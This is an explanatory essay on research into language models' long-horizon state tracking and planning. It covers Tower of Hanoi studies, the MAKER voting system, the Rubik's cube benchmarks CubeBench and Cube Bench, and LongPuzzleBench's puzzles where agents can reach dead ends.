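The best-known argument about long procedures concerns the Tower of Hanoi. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves and 10 take 1,023.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini to write out a full solution to the Tower of Hanoi, and a program checked each move. Claude was almost perfect with five disks, but the models began to fail at seven or eight and scored zero soon after that. Putting the algorithm in the prompt made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models are fundamentally limited in following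 logical steps.

The pⁿ formula would produce part of this pattern, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and therefore roughly squares the chance of success.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 1% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0% | 36% |

A sudden drop in accuracy over a few disks can therefore come from a small, constant error rate. But with a constant rate, the first error would come at about the same move in any long solution, and Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks after getting past move 100 with 10. The models also wrote less reasoning as they approached the sizes they could not solve, which the formula does not explain. Monti and colleagues did not see this reduction in SokoBench.

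*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, argues that the test itself caused many of the failures. A move takes about 10 tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows full solutions for only about 12 disks. Models can also stop voluntarily, as in one replication where a model wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". In a few trials, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and they nearly always succeeded.

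Lawsen also found that some versions of River Crossing, another of Apple's puzzles, had no solution. In this puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river without breaking rules about who may be left together. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the models scored zero for not solving it.

Shojaee and colleagues responded with a revised version that removed the River Crossing problems with six or more pairs and the Hanoi problems with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that most models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. In the eight-disk Hanoi puzzle, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 or 50 of 255, long before the models could have run out of tokens.

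Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, and output limits could explain failures on very large puzzles, but neither objection explains a wrong move early in an eight-disk solution. Writing a program shows that a model knows the algorithm, but it doesn't test state tracking, because the computer running the program keeps track of the disks.

The lack of improvement when models are given the algorithm also has a simpler explanation than the one in the Apple paper. Sinha and colleagues point out that the models start by following the correct plan for many moves, so they already know it, and being given it again does little to help them carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues also found no improvement in a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping, but the algorithm they supplied there tries moves and backtracks when they fail, so the models still had to search for a solution.

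*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) raises the concern, opposite to Lawsen's, that asking for the whole solution at once may make Hanoi easier, because a model can reproduce a memorised list of moves without tracking where the disks are.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini date from early 2025, so the sizes at which they failed do not apply to current models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, on Hanoi and eight other puzzles. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and dropped sharply beyond a size that depended on the puzzle. The paper treats abrupt drops as a sign that models rely on pattern matching instead of following an algorithm. The table above shows that, at least for Hanoi, an abrupt drop is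 weak evidence of this. The sizes at which the leading models of late 2026 would start to fail are still unknown.

### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning.

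MAKER calls a language model several times for each move. Each call receives the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The model never sees the rest of the history. The system repeats the call until one answer has three more votes than any other, then passes the position from that answer to the next step. It discards any response that is too long or misformatted, because such responses are more likely to be wrong.

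If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the probability that the right one wins by a lead of k votes is

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

With 99.9% accuracy per step and no voting, the system would make about 1,000 errors over the whole puzzle. Requiring an answer to lead by three votes before it is accepted would reduce the error rate to about one in a billion steps and raise the chance of a perfect solution to about 99.9%.

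Voting works this well only if the votes don't share errors. In two tests on the same 10,000 steps, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same step wrong both times. But in the full run, a few steps were unusually difficult for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. If a wrong answer is more common than the right one at even a single step, more votes make failure more likely.

Sinha and colleagues gained little from voting on their running totals. One likely reason is that all the votes at a given turn were based on the same long history, including any mistakes in it. Each of MAKER's calls, by contrast, starts with only the current position. Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks. This suggests that much of the difficulty in a long procedure comes from the accumulated history rather than the size of the puzzle.

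MAKER shows that a system can keep an accurate state for a million steps even if the model inside it is fairly weak. The harness stores the position and the model updates it one move at a time, so the result doesn't show that the model could do this alone. The method also requires a known strategy and a position short enough to pass on in full.

### What the model sees along the way

These tests differ in how much information the model gets while it works.

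| Test | What the model produces | What it receives after each step |
|---|---|---|
| Running total, one word per turn (Sinha and colleagues) | A new total each turn | The next word, but not whether its total is right |
| Running total, all words at once (Sinha and colleagues) | One final total | Nothing |
| MD5 (Pai and Xian) | One tool call at a time | The result for the numbers it sent, even if they were wrong |
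| Corridors without tools (Monti and colleagues) | A complete list of moves | Nothing |
| Tower of Hanoi (Shojaee and colleagues) | A complete list of moves | Nothing |
| Tower of Hanoi with tool calls (*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*) | One move at a time | The true new position |
| MAKER (Meyerson and colleagues) | One move and position per call | The position that won the vote, which nothing checks against a real puzzle |

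Only the Hanoi test with tool calls shows the model the true state after every move, and it also blocks illegal moves. In the other tests, a model that loses track of the state can correct itself only from its own earlier work. Most interactive puzzles are closer to the tool-call version, but the agent may make a legal move that it can't undo before it notices a mistake.

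## Rubik's cube tests of perception, updating and planning

An agent can undo any move on a Rubik's cube, so no mistake makes the puzzle unsolvable. Each turn has only one possible result, so a program can check the agent's work at every step. The cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible states, far too many to memorise or try one by one. Programs can calculate the fewest moves needed to solve a given state, which lets researchers choose how hard each task is. If a half turn counts as one move, no state needs more than 20.

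### What a turn changes

A quarter turn of one face moves 20 of the cube's 54 stickers, eight on the face itself and 12 on the faces around it. The next turn may move some of the same stickers, so the order of turns matters.

For example, let R be a clockwise quarter turn of the right face and U a clockwise quarter turn of the top face. R moves the right-hand column of the front face to the top face, and U moves the top row of the front face to the left face. The sticker in the top right corner of the front face is in both that column and that row. If R comes first, the sticker moves to the back of the top face, and U then moves it to the front right corner of that face. If U comes first, the sticker moves to the left face and stays there, because R doesn't move any stickers on that face.

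| Starting place on the front face | After R, then U | After U, then R |
|---|---|---|
| Top right corner | Top face, front right corner | Left face, top corner nearest the front |
| Middle of the right edge | Top face, middle of the front edge | Top face, middle of the right edge |
| Bottom right corner | Top face, front left corner | Top face, front right corner |
| Middle of the top edge | Left face, middle of the top edge | Left face, middle of the top edge |

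An agent therefore can't add up the turns of each face separately. The last row shows that some stickers end up in the same place either way, so a test that checks only a few stickers can miss a mistake. Scoring each sticker separately is also too generous, because a model that ignored a turn would still have at least 34 of the 54 stickers (63%) right.

The most direct test of updating would give a model a state and a list of moves, then ask for the resulting state. *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (2026) includes a test like this for models trained on the task. The model starts with the colours on three visible faces and predicts them after each of 20 given moves. The final prediction counts only if every sticker is right. One model succeeded 99.17% of the time, but it received the true earlier states, so the figure doesn't measure how well it could carry its own predictions through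 all 20 moves, only how well it applied a single one.

Researchers have also read cube states from the activations of transformers trained on the cube. The language-model tests below measure updating less directly, through the moves a model chooses or the effects it predicts.

### CubeBench

Gao and colleagues published CubeBench in December 2025. It has three tiers, which differ in how they show the cube to the agent. In the first, the agent receives the whole state as a string of 54 letters, one for the colour of each sticker. In the second, it receives a picture of the whole cube unfolded flat. In the third, it sees either one face or the three faces that meet at a corner, and it can change its viewpoint to see the rest.

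A task's depth is the fewest moves that will solve it. Short tasks have depths of 1 to 4, and long tasks have depths of 8, 12, 16 and 20. Each depth has only five starting states, so every score below is based on 20 tasks, and a score of 0.05 means the agent solved one. A full run of GPT-5 on all 160 tasks cost about $153, so a larger sample would not have been very expensive.

The agent has 20 steps and 30 minutes. In each step, it writes its reasoning, runs a program and sees the output. One program can turn the cube thousands of times, so the agent can make far more than 20 moves.

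GPT-5 solved 15 of the 20 short tasks when it received the state as text. The next best models, gpt-oss-120b and Grok-4, solved four each. None of the 17 language models solved any long task in any tier. A model that could solve one long task in ten would still fail all 20 about 12% of the time, so one score of zero is weak evidence that a model can't solve them. But the strongest models also failed every task at depth 8 when Gao and colleagues gave them three attempts at each. Their appendix includes an example of GPT-5 solving a cube labelled depth 8, but the solution took only four moves, so the label is probably wrong.

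Most of GPT-5's success came from search. In that example, it scrambled the cube, made one turn, and compared the letters before and after to work out where each turn sends every sticker. It then wrote a program that simulated turns and tried sequences of them until one solved the cube. On short text tasks, GPT-5 averaged about 86,000 moves per task, compared with fewer than four for Grok-4. When GPT-5 searched this way, Python code did most of the updating.

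Gao and colleagues therefore repeated the short text tasks without code, so agents had to list their moves in advance. GPT-5's score fell from 0.75 to 0.25 and gpt-oss-120b's from 0.20 to zero. Grok-4 went from four solved tasks to six and Gemini 2.5 Pro from two to three, but these changes are too small to mean much. GPT-5's fall is unlikely to be chance, though a model could score 0.25 by solving only the five cubes that were one move from solved. The result shows that GPT-5 relied on code, but not whether the model without code had more trouble imagining the effects of turns or finding a good sequence of them.

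### Rewards for getting closer

In another experiment, the agent received a numerical reward after each move that indicated whether the cube was closer to being solved. Depending on the version, this reward was the change in the number of solved faces, correctly placed stickers, or completed stages of a beginner's method that solves the cube in seven stages.

| GPT-5 on short tasks | Text | Unfolded picture | One face | Corner view |
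|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Solved faces | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Correct stickers | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Stages of the beginner's method | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

The rewards helped most when the cube was hard to see. In the corner view, GPT-5 solved one task without rewards and as many as ten with them. In one run, its program chose every move by trying it and checking the reward, and requested a picture only at the end, so the improvement does not mean that GPT-5 got better at reading the pictures.

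None of the rewards helped any of the three models solve a long task. Gao and colleagues conclude that local feedback cannot make up for a fundamental deficit in long-horizon state tracking. A simpler explanation is that rewards like these are a poor guide to solving a cube. As Utsho and colleagues note, solving a cube often requires disordering it temporarily, so an agent that always takes the move with the best immediate reward will get stuck even if it knows the state perfectly.

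GPT-5 got stuck in this way on a cube only three moves from solved. It made more than 1,200 moves guided by the stages reward without lasting progress. It later stopped using the reward, tried instead to complete a cross on one face, and did so immediately.

### What the solver takes away

In the third experiment, agents could call a solver, a standard program that takes a cube's state and returns moves that solve it. One version required the agent to rearrange the 54 letters into the solver's format, and the other accepted CubeBench's format.

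| Pass rate on long tasks | No solver | Solver with its own format | Solver that accepts CubeBench's format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, text | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5, unfolded picture | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5, one face | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5, corner view | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 0.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, any picture | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 0.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
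| Claude Sonnet 4, any picture | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Gao and colleagues use the gap between the first two columns to diagnose why agents fail the long text tasks. They call the missing ability "high-level, multi-step planning, or Long-Horizon State Tracking", which treats planning and state tracking as the same thing. The two are related, since errors in the states an agent imagines while planning would ruin the plan. But an agent can imagine every state correctly and still not know which sequence of moves to try.

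Giving an agent a solver can't show whether its problem is tracking or planning, because the solver removes the need for both. The solver needs only the starting state, and the agent can then carry out the list of moves it returns without knowing what the cube looks like during the solve. A solver would therefore help an agent that was bad at either tracking or planning, even if it was good at the other.

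Other features of CubeBench suggest that planning is the larger problem. In the text tier, an agent can request the complete true state after every move and can undo any move, so it effectively has a perfect simulator of the cube. It therefore has much less need to predict the results of turns, especially if it searches with a program, but it must still decide which turns to try. Agents with only this help solved no long tasks, while agents with a solver solved most or all of them.

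The number of possible sequences also rises very quickly. In one of GPT-5's searches, there were 12 states after one quarter turn, 114 after two and 1,068 after three. At that rate, there are about 10,000 states four quarter turns away and tens of millions eight turns away. GPT-5 averaged about 438,000 moves on long text tasks, enough to search every state four turns away but only a small fraction of those eight turns away. A simple search would therefore produce a sharp drop between depths 4 and 8, even with perfect tracking.

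Better search methods need to examine far fewer states. On a cube at depth 12, GPT-5 tried to search forwards from the scrambled cube and backwards from the solved one until the two searches met. It had stored 9,732 states from the backward search when the forward search exceeded the computing limit and the system stopped the program. Gao and colleagues say the search failed because it couldn't discard enough unpromising states.

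The tests also included a small neural network trained by trial and error to choose turns. It reads the complete current state before each turn, so it has nothing to remember or update. It matched GPT-5's 0.75 on short tasks with at most 16 moves each, and also scored 0.00 on long tasks, where it could make up to 400. An agent can therefore score zero without a tracking deficit, although the network and the language models may have failed for different reasons.

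In one failed run, gpt-oss-120b clearly misread the cube's state. After several searches had failed at depth 8, it switched to the beginner's method, and at step 10 it wrote that it had solved the first two layers. At step 13, it wrote that it had been matching some positions in the string to the wrong places on the cube, and it started again. It could have made the same mistake before making any turns.

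A better way to separate tracking from planning is to vary only whether the agent sees the updated state. *From Building Blocks to Planning* (2025) tests each model this way on other spatial tasks, once with a map that changes after every action and once with a map that stays as it was at the start. With the cube, the second condition would require the agent to keep track of its own turns. Doing well with updated states and badly without them would be good evidence of a tracking problem.

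The gap between the two solvers in the table measures the ability to translate one description of a cube into another. In one run, GPT-5 did this by brute force, searching the 4,096 ways of rotating the six faces until it found one that gave a possible cube. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17 of 20 long text tasks with the same solver but only 7 of 20 short ones. The translation is no harder for a nearly solved cube, so the difference suggests that the model's success depended on something other than depth, such as which method it happened to try.

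### Looking at part of the cube

In the partial-view tier, most of the cube is hidden at any moment. The agent has to decide where to look, remember what it saw and fit the views together. If it turns a face, it must also update its record of the stickers it can no longer see.

In this tier, an agent with a solver can look at all six faces before it makes a single turn, so it can treat the task as a static question spread over several pictures. GPT-5's score of 1.00 on long tasks in the one-face view shows that it could assemble those pictures into a complete state, but not that it could keep a hidden state up to date while turning the cube.

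Without a solver, GPT-5 solved 8 of the 20 short tasks in the one-face view, twice as many as with the unfolded picture, which shows the whole cube. Gao and colleagues attribute its success in the one-face view to the regular grid of squares, which a program can read easily. Reading the squares this way fails in the corner view, where the faces appear at an angle. The scores can't show whether an agent revises a mistaken belief about a hidden face, because CubeBench includes no questions about what the agent believes.

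All three models scored 0.00 in the corner view with either solver, and one of GPT-5's failures shows why. Its program sampled coloured points from five viewpoints, grouped them into stickers and tried to arrange the stickers into faces. It never found the face with the yellow centre, so it filled that face in with nine yellow stickers. The solver rejected the result because a real cube has exactly nine stickers of each colour. GPT-5 had not yet turned a face, so this was a failure of perception.

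An agent can also use the rule of nine stickers per colour to check its reading of the cube. In a run with the unfolded picture, GPT-5 noticed that it had counted too few white stickers, found that its program was ignoring nearly white pixels, and fixed the problem. Many puzzles have no such check, so an agent could misread them without noticing.

### Cube Bench

*Cube Bench* (Anand and Shareghi, 2025), a separate benchmark with almost the same name, tests smaller parts of the task. It scores seven models that accept images (Gemini 2.5 Pro and six open models) on reading the cube, choosing a move, predicting a move's effect, carrying out several moves and recovering from an error. Most of the tests use cubes one to three moves from solved.

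In the reading test, the model sees an unfolded picture of the cube and reports the nine stickers on the front face. In the prediction test, it receives a text description of the cube's state and a possible move, and says whether the number of moves needed to solve the cube would decrease, increase or stay the same after that move. The table gives the results for three of the models.

| Test and model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
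|---|---|---|---|
| Front face read perfectly, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 90% | 84% |
| Front face read perfectly, GLM-4.5V | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Front face read perfectly, Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 68% | 43% | 19% |
| Effect of a move predicted, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 65% | 62% |
| Effect of a move predicted, GLM-4.5V | 36% | 30% | 29% |
| Effect of a move predicted, Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 32% | 39% | 41% |

GLM-4.5V was the best at reading the cube but was no better than chance at predicting what a move would do. Given both text and a picture of a cube one move from solved, it chose the correct move from four options 31% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96% on the same test. Anand and Shareghi conclude that accurate perception does not guarantee good actions, and GLM-4.5V's results strongly support this.

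Lightly scrambled cubes inflate the reading scores. A third of one-move scrambles turn the front or back face, which leaves the front face a single colour. A model that always reported nine stickers of the same colour could therefore get a third of the faces completely right at depth 1. Gemma 3 scored 31% and Llama 4 Scout 36% at that depth, and both dropped to 3% at depth 3.

The move-choice test at depth 1 tests updating almost exclusively. It requires almost no planning because the model can apply each of the four moves to the state and see which one solves the cube. The prompt told models to output only a letter, so a model that doesn't reason before answering had to work out the turns without writing anything down. This may explain some of the gap between Gemini and the open models. It can't explain all of it, because the open model Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking does reason first and still scored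 between 19% and 32%.

The prediction test is a less direct test of updating. At depth 1, the model only has to work out which face the scramble turned, not the new state. Undoing that turn solves the cube, any other turn of the same face leaves it one move from solved, and a turn of any other face leaves it two moves from solved. At greater depths, the model has to know how far the new state is from solved, and even a model that updated every sticker correctly might misjudge that distance. The fall in Gemini's accuracy from 79% to 62% could come from errors in updating the state or in judging its distance from solved.

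Anand and Shareghi also report Cohen's κ, which corrects accuracy for lucky guesses:

κ = (accuracy − accuracy expected by chance) ÷ (1 − accuracy expected by chance)

A κ of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Gemini's κ was 0.68 at depth 1 and 0.44 at depth 3, while no open model got above 0.09 at any depth. Correcting for chance matters for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, whose accuracy rose with depth. It mostly predicted that a move would make things worse, and its κ at depth 3 was only 0.09.

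### Carrying out several moves

In the multi-step test, the model chooses one of four moves, the program carries it out, and the model receives the true new state before choosing again. The run ends at the first move that doesn't bring the cube closer to solved, and all remaining steps count as wrong. Gemini's score fell from 90% at depth 1 to 10% on the hardest cubes. The open models' scores fell from 20–26% to 6–9%.

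Anand and Shareghi describe this as a collapse in sequential reasoning. For the open models, the scoring rule accounts for most of the fall. If a model chooses correctly with probability q at every step, its expected score at depth d is

(q + q² + … + qᵈ) ÷ d

A model that guesses among four moves, one of them right, would score 25% at depth 1, 16% at depth 2, 11% at depth 3 and 8% at depth 4. The open models' scores are close to these, so they were probably guessing even at depth 1 rather than losing an ability as depth increased.

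Gemini's fall is real, because it would have scored 77% at depth 4 if it had kept choosing correctly 90% of the time. But the fall is weak evidence that Gemini lost track of the cube, because it received the true state before every choice. A more likely cause is that good moves are harder to recognise when the cube is further from solved. That would hurt the first choice most, and a model that gets the first choice wrong also loses every later step.

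Across the seven models, κ and the multi-step score at depth 1 were almost perfectly correlated (0.997). Anand and Shareghi take this as a sign that predicting a move's effect and choosing good moves are linked. But the correlation depends heavily on Gemini, since the other six models were close to chance on both tests. With one strong model and six weak ones, almost any two tests of the cube would be highly correlated.

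### Recovering from an error

For cubes that started three moves from solved, the recovery test gave models six more choices after their first mistake. Gemini solved 40%, and no open model solved more than 8%. The reported confidence interval for Gemini runs from 12% to 77%, which is what two successes in five attempts would give. The intervals for the open models imply 25 or 50 attempts each. Gemini's recovery rate is therefore very uncertain, though probably higher than the open models' rates.

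No model solved a cube with its first choice after a mistake, which Anand and Shareghi interpret as weak immediate repair. In many cases no single move could have solved the cube, because it was still at least three moves from solved after a wrong first move.

Another test measured whether models could correct an answer by reconsidering it. The models answered the questions about cubes one move from solved again, after a prompt told them that their earlier answer was wrong but didn't give the right one. The three Qwen models gained 11 to 14 percentage points, but GLM-4.5V lost 15. A model that picked one of the other three options at random would correct 33% of its wrong answers. The Qwen models corrected between 28% and 36%, so their gains don't show that they understood their mistakes. They also changed at least half of the answers that had been right.

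### Newer models

The language models in both benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier. *Thinking with Patterns* (Jian, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used CubeBench's pictures and solver to test newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model reads all 54 stickers from a picture of a scrambled cube, and the solver then finds the moves.

When the models had to transcribe the whole picture at once, GPT-5.4 got 26% of the stickers right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 19%, compared with about 17% for guessing among six colours. Neither model transcribed any cube accurately enough for the solver to solve it. When the models could crop the picture and view parts of it separately, GPT-5.4 got 99% of the stickers right and 96% of the cubes solved, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91% and 71%.

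If errors had been spread evenly, Gemini's 91% accuracy per sticker would have let it read fewer than 1% of cubes perfectly. It must therefore have read most cubes perfectly and a minority very badly. Some failures may not have been failures of perception, because Jian and colleagues failed any run in which the model used code for anything except cropping. GPT-5 had no such restriction in CubeBench and often wrote programs to analyse the pixels, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

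Cropping did not help every model, as Qwen3 VL 235B still read only 17% of the stickers correctly when it chose its own crops. All three models reached 100% with a harness that went through the cube one sticker at a time. However, the appendix describes that harness as taking stickers from the ground truth, so the 100% may be weak evidence of how well the models could see.

This test ends before the model makes a turn, so it measures perception but not updating. The zeros on CubeBench's long tasks are also weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. CubeBench allows code, so a model that could write an efficient solver within the time limit could pass the long text tasks without getting any better at working out the effect of a turn itself.

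## Puzzles that keep every move and can become unsolvable

Unlike a Rubik's cube, some puzzles can become unsolvable. In an ordinary Sokoban level, the player can push boxes but can't pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the level is lost. The push is legal, the game shows no warning, and the player can often go on moving other boxes for a long time. (SokoBench's corridors leave no room for this mistake.)

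A dead end is a state reached by legal moves from which the puzzle can no longer be solved. A state is solvable if it meets the goal or if at least one legal action leads to a solvable state. Because this definition is recursive, checking a state can mean following every possible line of play to its end. An agent can therefore know exactly where every piece is and still be wrong about whether it can finish the puzzle.

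### LongPuzzleBench

*LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) consists of 114 levels in six puzzle games. Agents play in a browser, using screenshots, clicks, drags and key presses. The levels form 16 objectives, each with up to ten levels of one game at one difficulty. The agent has 60 minutes per objective, receives no rules and can't skip a level.

Two of the games can become unsolvable. In Bolt Unscrew, the player moves screws from hole to hole to release the boards they hold in place. In Nut and Bolt, the player sorts coloured nuts until each stack has a single colour, and can move nuts only onto an empty bolt or onto a nut of the same colour. In the other four games, including the sliding-vehicle puzzle Rush Hour, a bad move only makes the solution longer.

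The games give no signal when a level becomes unsolvable, so the agent has to recognize this itself and restart the level. In ARC-AGI-3, another set of games, agents also restart levels themselves, but only after the game signals that the level is over.

One person played each objective once and solved all 16. The table shows some of the results from September 2026. "Harder levels" are those above each game's easiest difficulty.

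| Player | Objectives solved | Harder levels solved | Objectives solved when the agent could run code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100% | 100% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.7% | 87.5% | 91.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.8% | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.1% | 64.7% | 88.3% |
| Kimi-k3 | 56.7% | 30.7% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 53.9% | 48.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33.9% | 9.0% | 36.1% |

GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of the 16 objectives. Its score is 91.7% rather than 94% because each game counts equally and its one failure was in Bolt Unscrew, which has only two objectives. Seven of the ten general-purpose models solved no objective above Medium difficulty. Four smaller models trained specifically to operate graphical interfaces solved no objectives. Zhang and colleagues tested no Claude or Gemini models and ran the OpenAI models at medium reasoning effort.

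Scores fall on harder objectives partly because the agent must clear several levels in a row. On the objectives with ten levels, Kimi-k3 solved 92.6% of the levels it reached. At that rate, the pⁿ formula gives a 46% chance of clearing all ten, and Kimi-k3 cleared them in four of eight attempts. Of the general-purpose models' 76 failed attempts without code, 41 ran out of time and 35 ended because the agent gave up early, mostly GPT-6 Luna and two GPT-5.6 models. A low score can therefore result from slow play or giving up as well as from bad moves.

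Running code helped some agents considerably, as it did in CubeBench. In Maze Paint, the player slides a ball around until it has painted every cell. GPT-5.6 Sol ran out of time on the last of the ten hardest levels when it played without code. With code, it copied the board into a program, searched for a solution and replayed the moves, and it finished all ten levels in 18 minutes. But no agent, with or without code, got past the fourth of the eight levels of Bolt Unscrew Hard.

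### Filling the last free hole

Every move in Bolt Unscrew needs a free hole to put the screw in. Releasing a board can open up a hole, but a move that releases nothing leaves one fewer free hole. When none are left, no screw can move, so an agent with h free holes loses the level if it makes h moves in a row that open no new hole.

The first level of Bolt Unscrew Hard has 24 boards. A known solution and the agents' usual attempt both start by removing four boards in three moves, which leaves two free holes. The solution's fourth move releases three more boards and reopens a hole. In 10 of 12 retries, the agent instead filled both holes without releasing any more boards, and got stuck with 20 still in place.

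Across all of Zhang and colleagues' retries, agents made 73 moves with one free hole left, and 55 of them ended the level. Some of the boards may already have been unsolvable before those moves, because the evaluation software records a dead end in Bolt Unscrew only when no screw can move. Levels that start with one free hole avoid this problem because they are known to be solvable at the start, and 15 of 17 first moves on them ended the level.

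Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents judge a move by its visible progress and overlook the options it leaves. But in 28 of the 55 fatal moves, the agent predicted in its stated reason that the move would release a board. If it had, the move might well have been good. These agents were wrong about what the move would do, perhaps because they misread which screws held the board, and they may still have understood that free holes matter.

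Maze Paint has no dead ends, but agents still got stuck returning to earlier states. Near the end of a level, the ball often has to cross painted cells, so a good move may paint nothing new. Once at least four-fifths of the board was painted, 30% of the moves in failed attempts returned the game to an exact earlier state, compared with 6% in successful attempts. The failed attempts may have been on harder levels, so the comparison doesn't show that the repetition caused the failures. GPT-6 Astra returned to an earlier state in 1% of observations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. An agent that keeps returning to the same state may see the current board correctly but fail to use its record of what it has already tried.

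### Recognising a dead end

To test whether agents notice a dead end, Zhang and colleagues restored 24 Bolt Unscrew boards on which no screw could move. GPT-5.6 Sol continued from each board under three conditions, for five minutes each time. A restart counted as prompt if it came within two minutes and ten actions.

| Message to the agent | Restarted promptly | Got back to a playable board | Blamed a missed click |
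|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 24 | 8 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| The board can't be completed and needs recovery | 22 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
| The same, plus the name of the restart button | 22 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

Without a message, the agent usually saw that the screw hadn't moved, but wrongly assumed that it had clicked in the wrong place and tried again. This is a sensible first guess in most software, where a click that does nothing has often missed its target. In seven of the eight runs that recovered without help, the agent first said that the holes were full or that the screw had nowhere to go.

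The agent already knew how to restart, since naming the restart button made no difference, but it lacked a reason to. However, the message included both a statement that the board was lost and an instruction to recover, so the agent may have improved partly by following the instruction. A message stating only that every hole was full would test whether the agent could infer that the board was lost.

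Models of the same generation also differed in how often they recovered from dead ends. In a smaller follow-up with six dead ends per model, GPT-5.6 Terra recovered from five without a message, GPT-5.6 Sol from two and GPT-5.6 Luna from none. With the message, each recovered from at least five.

A dead end in Nut and Bolt can be harder to recognise because legal moves may remain. The evaluation software had to search every reachable state to identify one. After reaching a dead end, the human player made a median of five more moves before using undo or restarting. In the follow-up, the three models never tried to recover in 27 trials with Nut and Bolt, even when the message stated that they needed to. Yet in the main evaluation, 80 of the 83 attempts in which agents reached a dead end in this game finished with an undo or a restart. Agents can therefore recover in Nut and Bolt, and the absence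 of recovery attempts in the follow-up may come from its short time limit, its small set of boards or its different harness.

### Trying again with a memory of the failure

Restarting gives the agent a solvable board, but the agent may make the same mistake again. In the next experiment, agents retried Bolt Unscrew levels they had just lost. Some agents kept no record of the failed attempt, some kept its normal history, and some kept a summary they had written of what went wrong. None of the 126 retries completed the level. In the main part of the experiment, 79% of retries ended in exactly the same dead end as before, and agents with the full history did so at least as often as agents with no record.

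The summaries help explain why. In all 24, the agents blamed a missed click or a missing observation and never mentioned that the free holes had run out. In 15, they advised continuing with the plan that had failed. The experiment therefore shows that an inaccurate explanation doesn't help, but not whether an accurate one would. The agents were also at a disadvantage because the history they summarized often stopped before the final board.

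The repeated dead ends are more informative than the lack of a successful retry, because even an agent that played perfectly might have run out of time. Each retry lasted five minutes, and no run in the earlier test with that limit got through more than 24 actions. The known solution to the first Hard level takes 16 moves, normally two clicks each. With an hour in the main evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol cleared the first two Hard levels.

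### Knowing the rules

Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents lose boards because nobody has told them the rules. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol a card with each game's rules and asked it at intervals to state them. By the end of a session, the card had raised the share of rules the agent stated correctly from 43% to 88%, but the share of levels it completed rose only from 50% to 60%. In 7 of the 16 sessions that ended with every rule stated correctly, the agent still left levels unsolved.

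Even the ten-point gain is uncertain. When a program handled the menus and moved the agent on to each new level, the card raised completion by only three points, from 62% to 65%. In a follow-up with three models and six objectives, the average gain was about nine points, but it varied widely between objectives.

The harness may matter more than the rules. In the main evaluation, without code or a rule card, GPT-5.6 Sol completed about 86% of levels, averaged over the same 16 objectives. In the experiments' sessions without a card, it completed 50%. The main harness kept the whole history until the context was full, while the experiments' harness kept up to 12 recent turns and four images, along with summaries. There were other differences too, so the gap doesn't show that losing the history caused the lower score. Still, all four experiments tested GPT-5.6 Sol in a harness where it plays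 much worse than it can.

### Knowing the board and judging what is still possible

Zhang and colleagues argue that the best agents match or exceed the human at tracking explicit state but are worse at judging which options remain after a move. They base this on comparing the human with GPT-6 Astra in two games.

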